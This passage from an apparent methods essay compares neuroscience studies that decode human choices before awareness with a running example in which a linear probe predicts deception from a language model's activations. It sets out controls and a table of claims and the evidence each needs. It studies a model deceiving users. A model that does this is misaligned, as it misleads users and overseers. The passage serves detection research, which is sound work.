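Neuroscientists have argued over similar evidence in people. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, scanned people who made a left or right movement whenever they felt like it. They reported that activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex could encode the choice up to 10 seconds before the person became aware of it. The accuracy was modest. The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives 55 to 60 per cent, and *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* reports up to 57 per cent in a follow-up. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both choices, 60 per cent accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, slightly below the 0.68 in the running example.

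Activity that precedes a choice need not be an intention. *Reading hidden intentions in the human brain* lists other possibilities, including preparing a movement, keeping the options in mind and remembering previous responses. Memory was a serious possibility because people are bad at choosing randomly. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, trained a classifier on people's earlier responses alone and predicted the next one about as accurately as researchers had from brain scans. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, raised the same objection to a study that predicted with 60 per cent accuracy whether people would add or subtract two numbers.

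Their classifier plays the same role as a text-only baseline, and matching the brain scans' accuracy didn't prove that the scans contained only a memory. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, conceded that the previous choice predicted the next one 62 to 64 per cent of the time. But if the scans predicted the next choice only through a memory of the last one, they would have to reveal that memory very clearly. Suppose the last choice predicts the next with 63 per cent accuracy, and the scan identifies the last choice with accuracy q. Its accuracy for the next choice is then

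0.63q + 0.37(1 − q)

To reach 60 per cent, q would have to be 88 per cent. When the researchers retrained their classifiers to identify the previous choice from the same activity, they found no decodable information about it. *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* describes this test as an accepted control.

If the researchers in the running example suspect that their probe predicts deception only by detecting the topic, they could similarly train a second probe to predict the topic from the same activations. If the topic probe does no better than chance, a linear signal for the topic can't explain the AUROC of 0.68. A high score would leave the question open, because the activations may contain information about both the topic and deception.

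This control rules out only one rival explanation. In *Predict or classify*, Rusconi and Valleriani (2016) simulated random decisions in which no earlier information predicted the choice, then aligned the trials by the moment of decision. A classifier still classified the choices better than chance using data from long before that moment. The running example would have a related problem if the researchers cut each deceptive transcript just before the lie but cut the honest ones at arbitrary points. They should use the same rule to cut every transcript, without looking at the outcome.

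Even a well-controlled score of this size would mean less for a language model than for a person, because it is in question whether a language model forms intentions at all. The human participants chose freely and reported when they had decided, so the dispute was about what the early signal reflected, not whether people form intentions.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

The running example supports the first claim below if the researchers fixed the layer and token in advance and kept related transcripts together when splitting the data. The probe's gain over the text baseline is calculated from the invented baseline scores used earlier. The remaining claims need experiments that the researchers haven't run, and a disposition can't be studied with only one model.

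| Claim | Evidence needed | A correct statement | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decodable here | A held-out AUROC reliably above 0.5 | "A linear probe predicts better than chance which of these transcripts lead to deception." | Supported: 0.68, interval 0.54 to 0.82 |
| 2. Beyond the text | A reliable gain over the best text-only classifier | "The probe predicts deception better than the text classifiers we tried." | Not shown: gain 0.07, interval −0.07 to 0.21 |
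| 3. Across datasets | Success without retraining on data built differently | "The same probe also predicts deception on these other datasets." | Not tested |
| 4. Used by the model | Edits of a natural size that change replies more than control edits do | "Changing this part of the activation changes how often the model deceives." | Not tested |
| 5a. An intention | Claim 4, plus a state that precedes the reply, guides the choice of means and weakens once the goal is met | "Before it replies, the model is in a state that steers it towards deceiving the user for this purpose." | Not tested |
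| 5b. A disposition | Several models or checkpoints with different measured tendencies, compared on the same varied prompts | "Across these models, the score rises with the tendency to deceive." | Not testable with one model |
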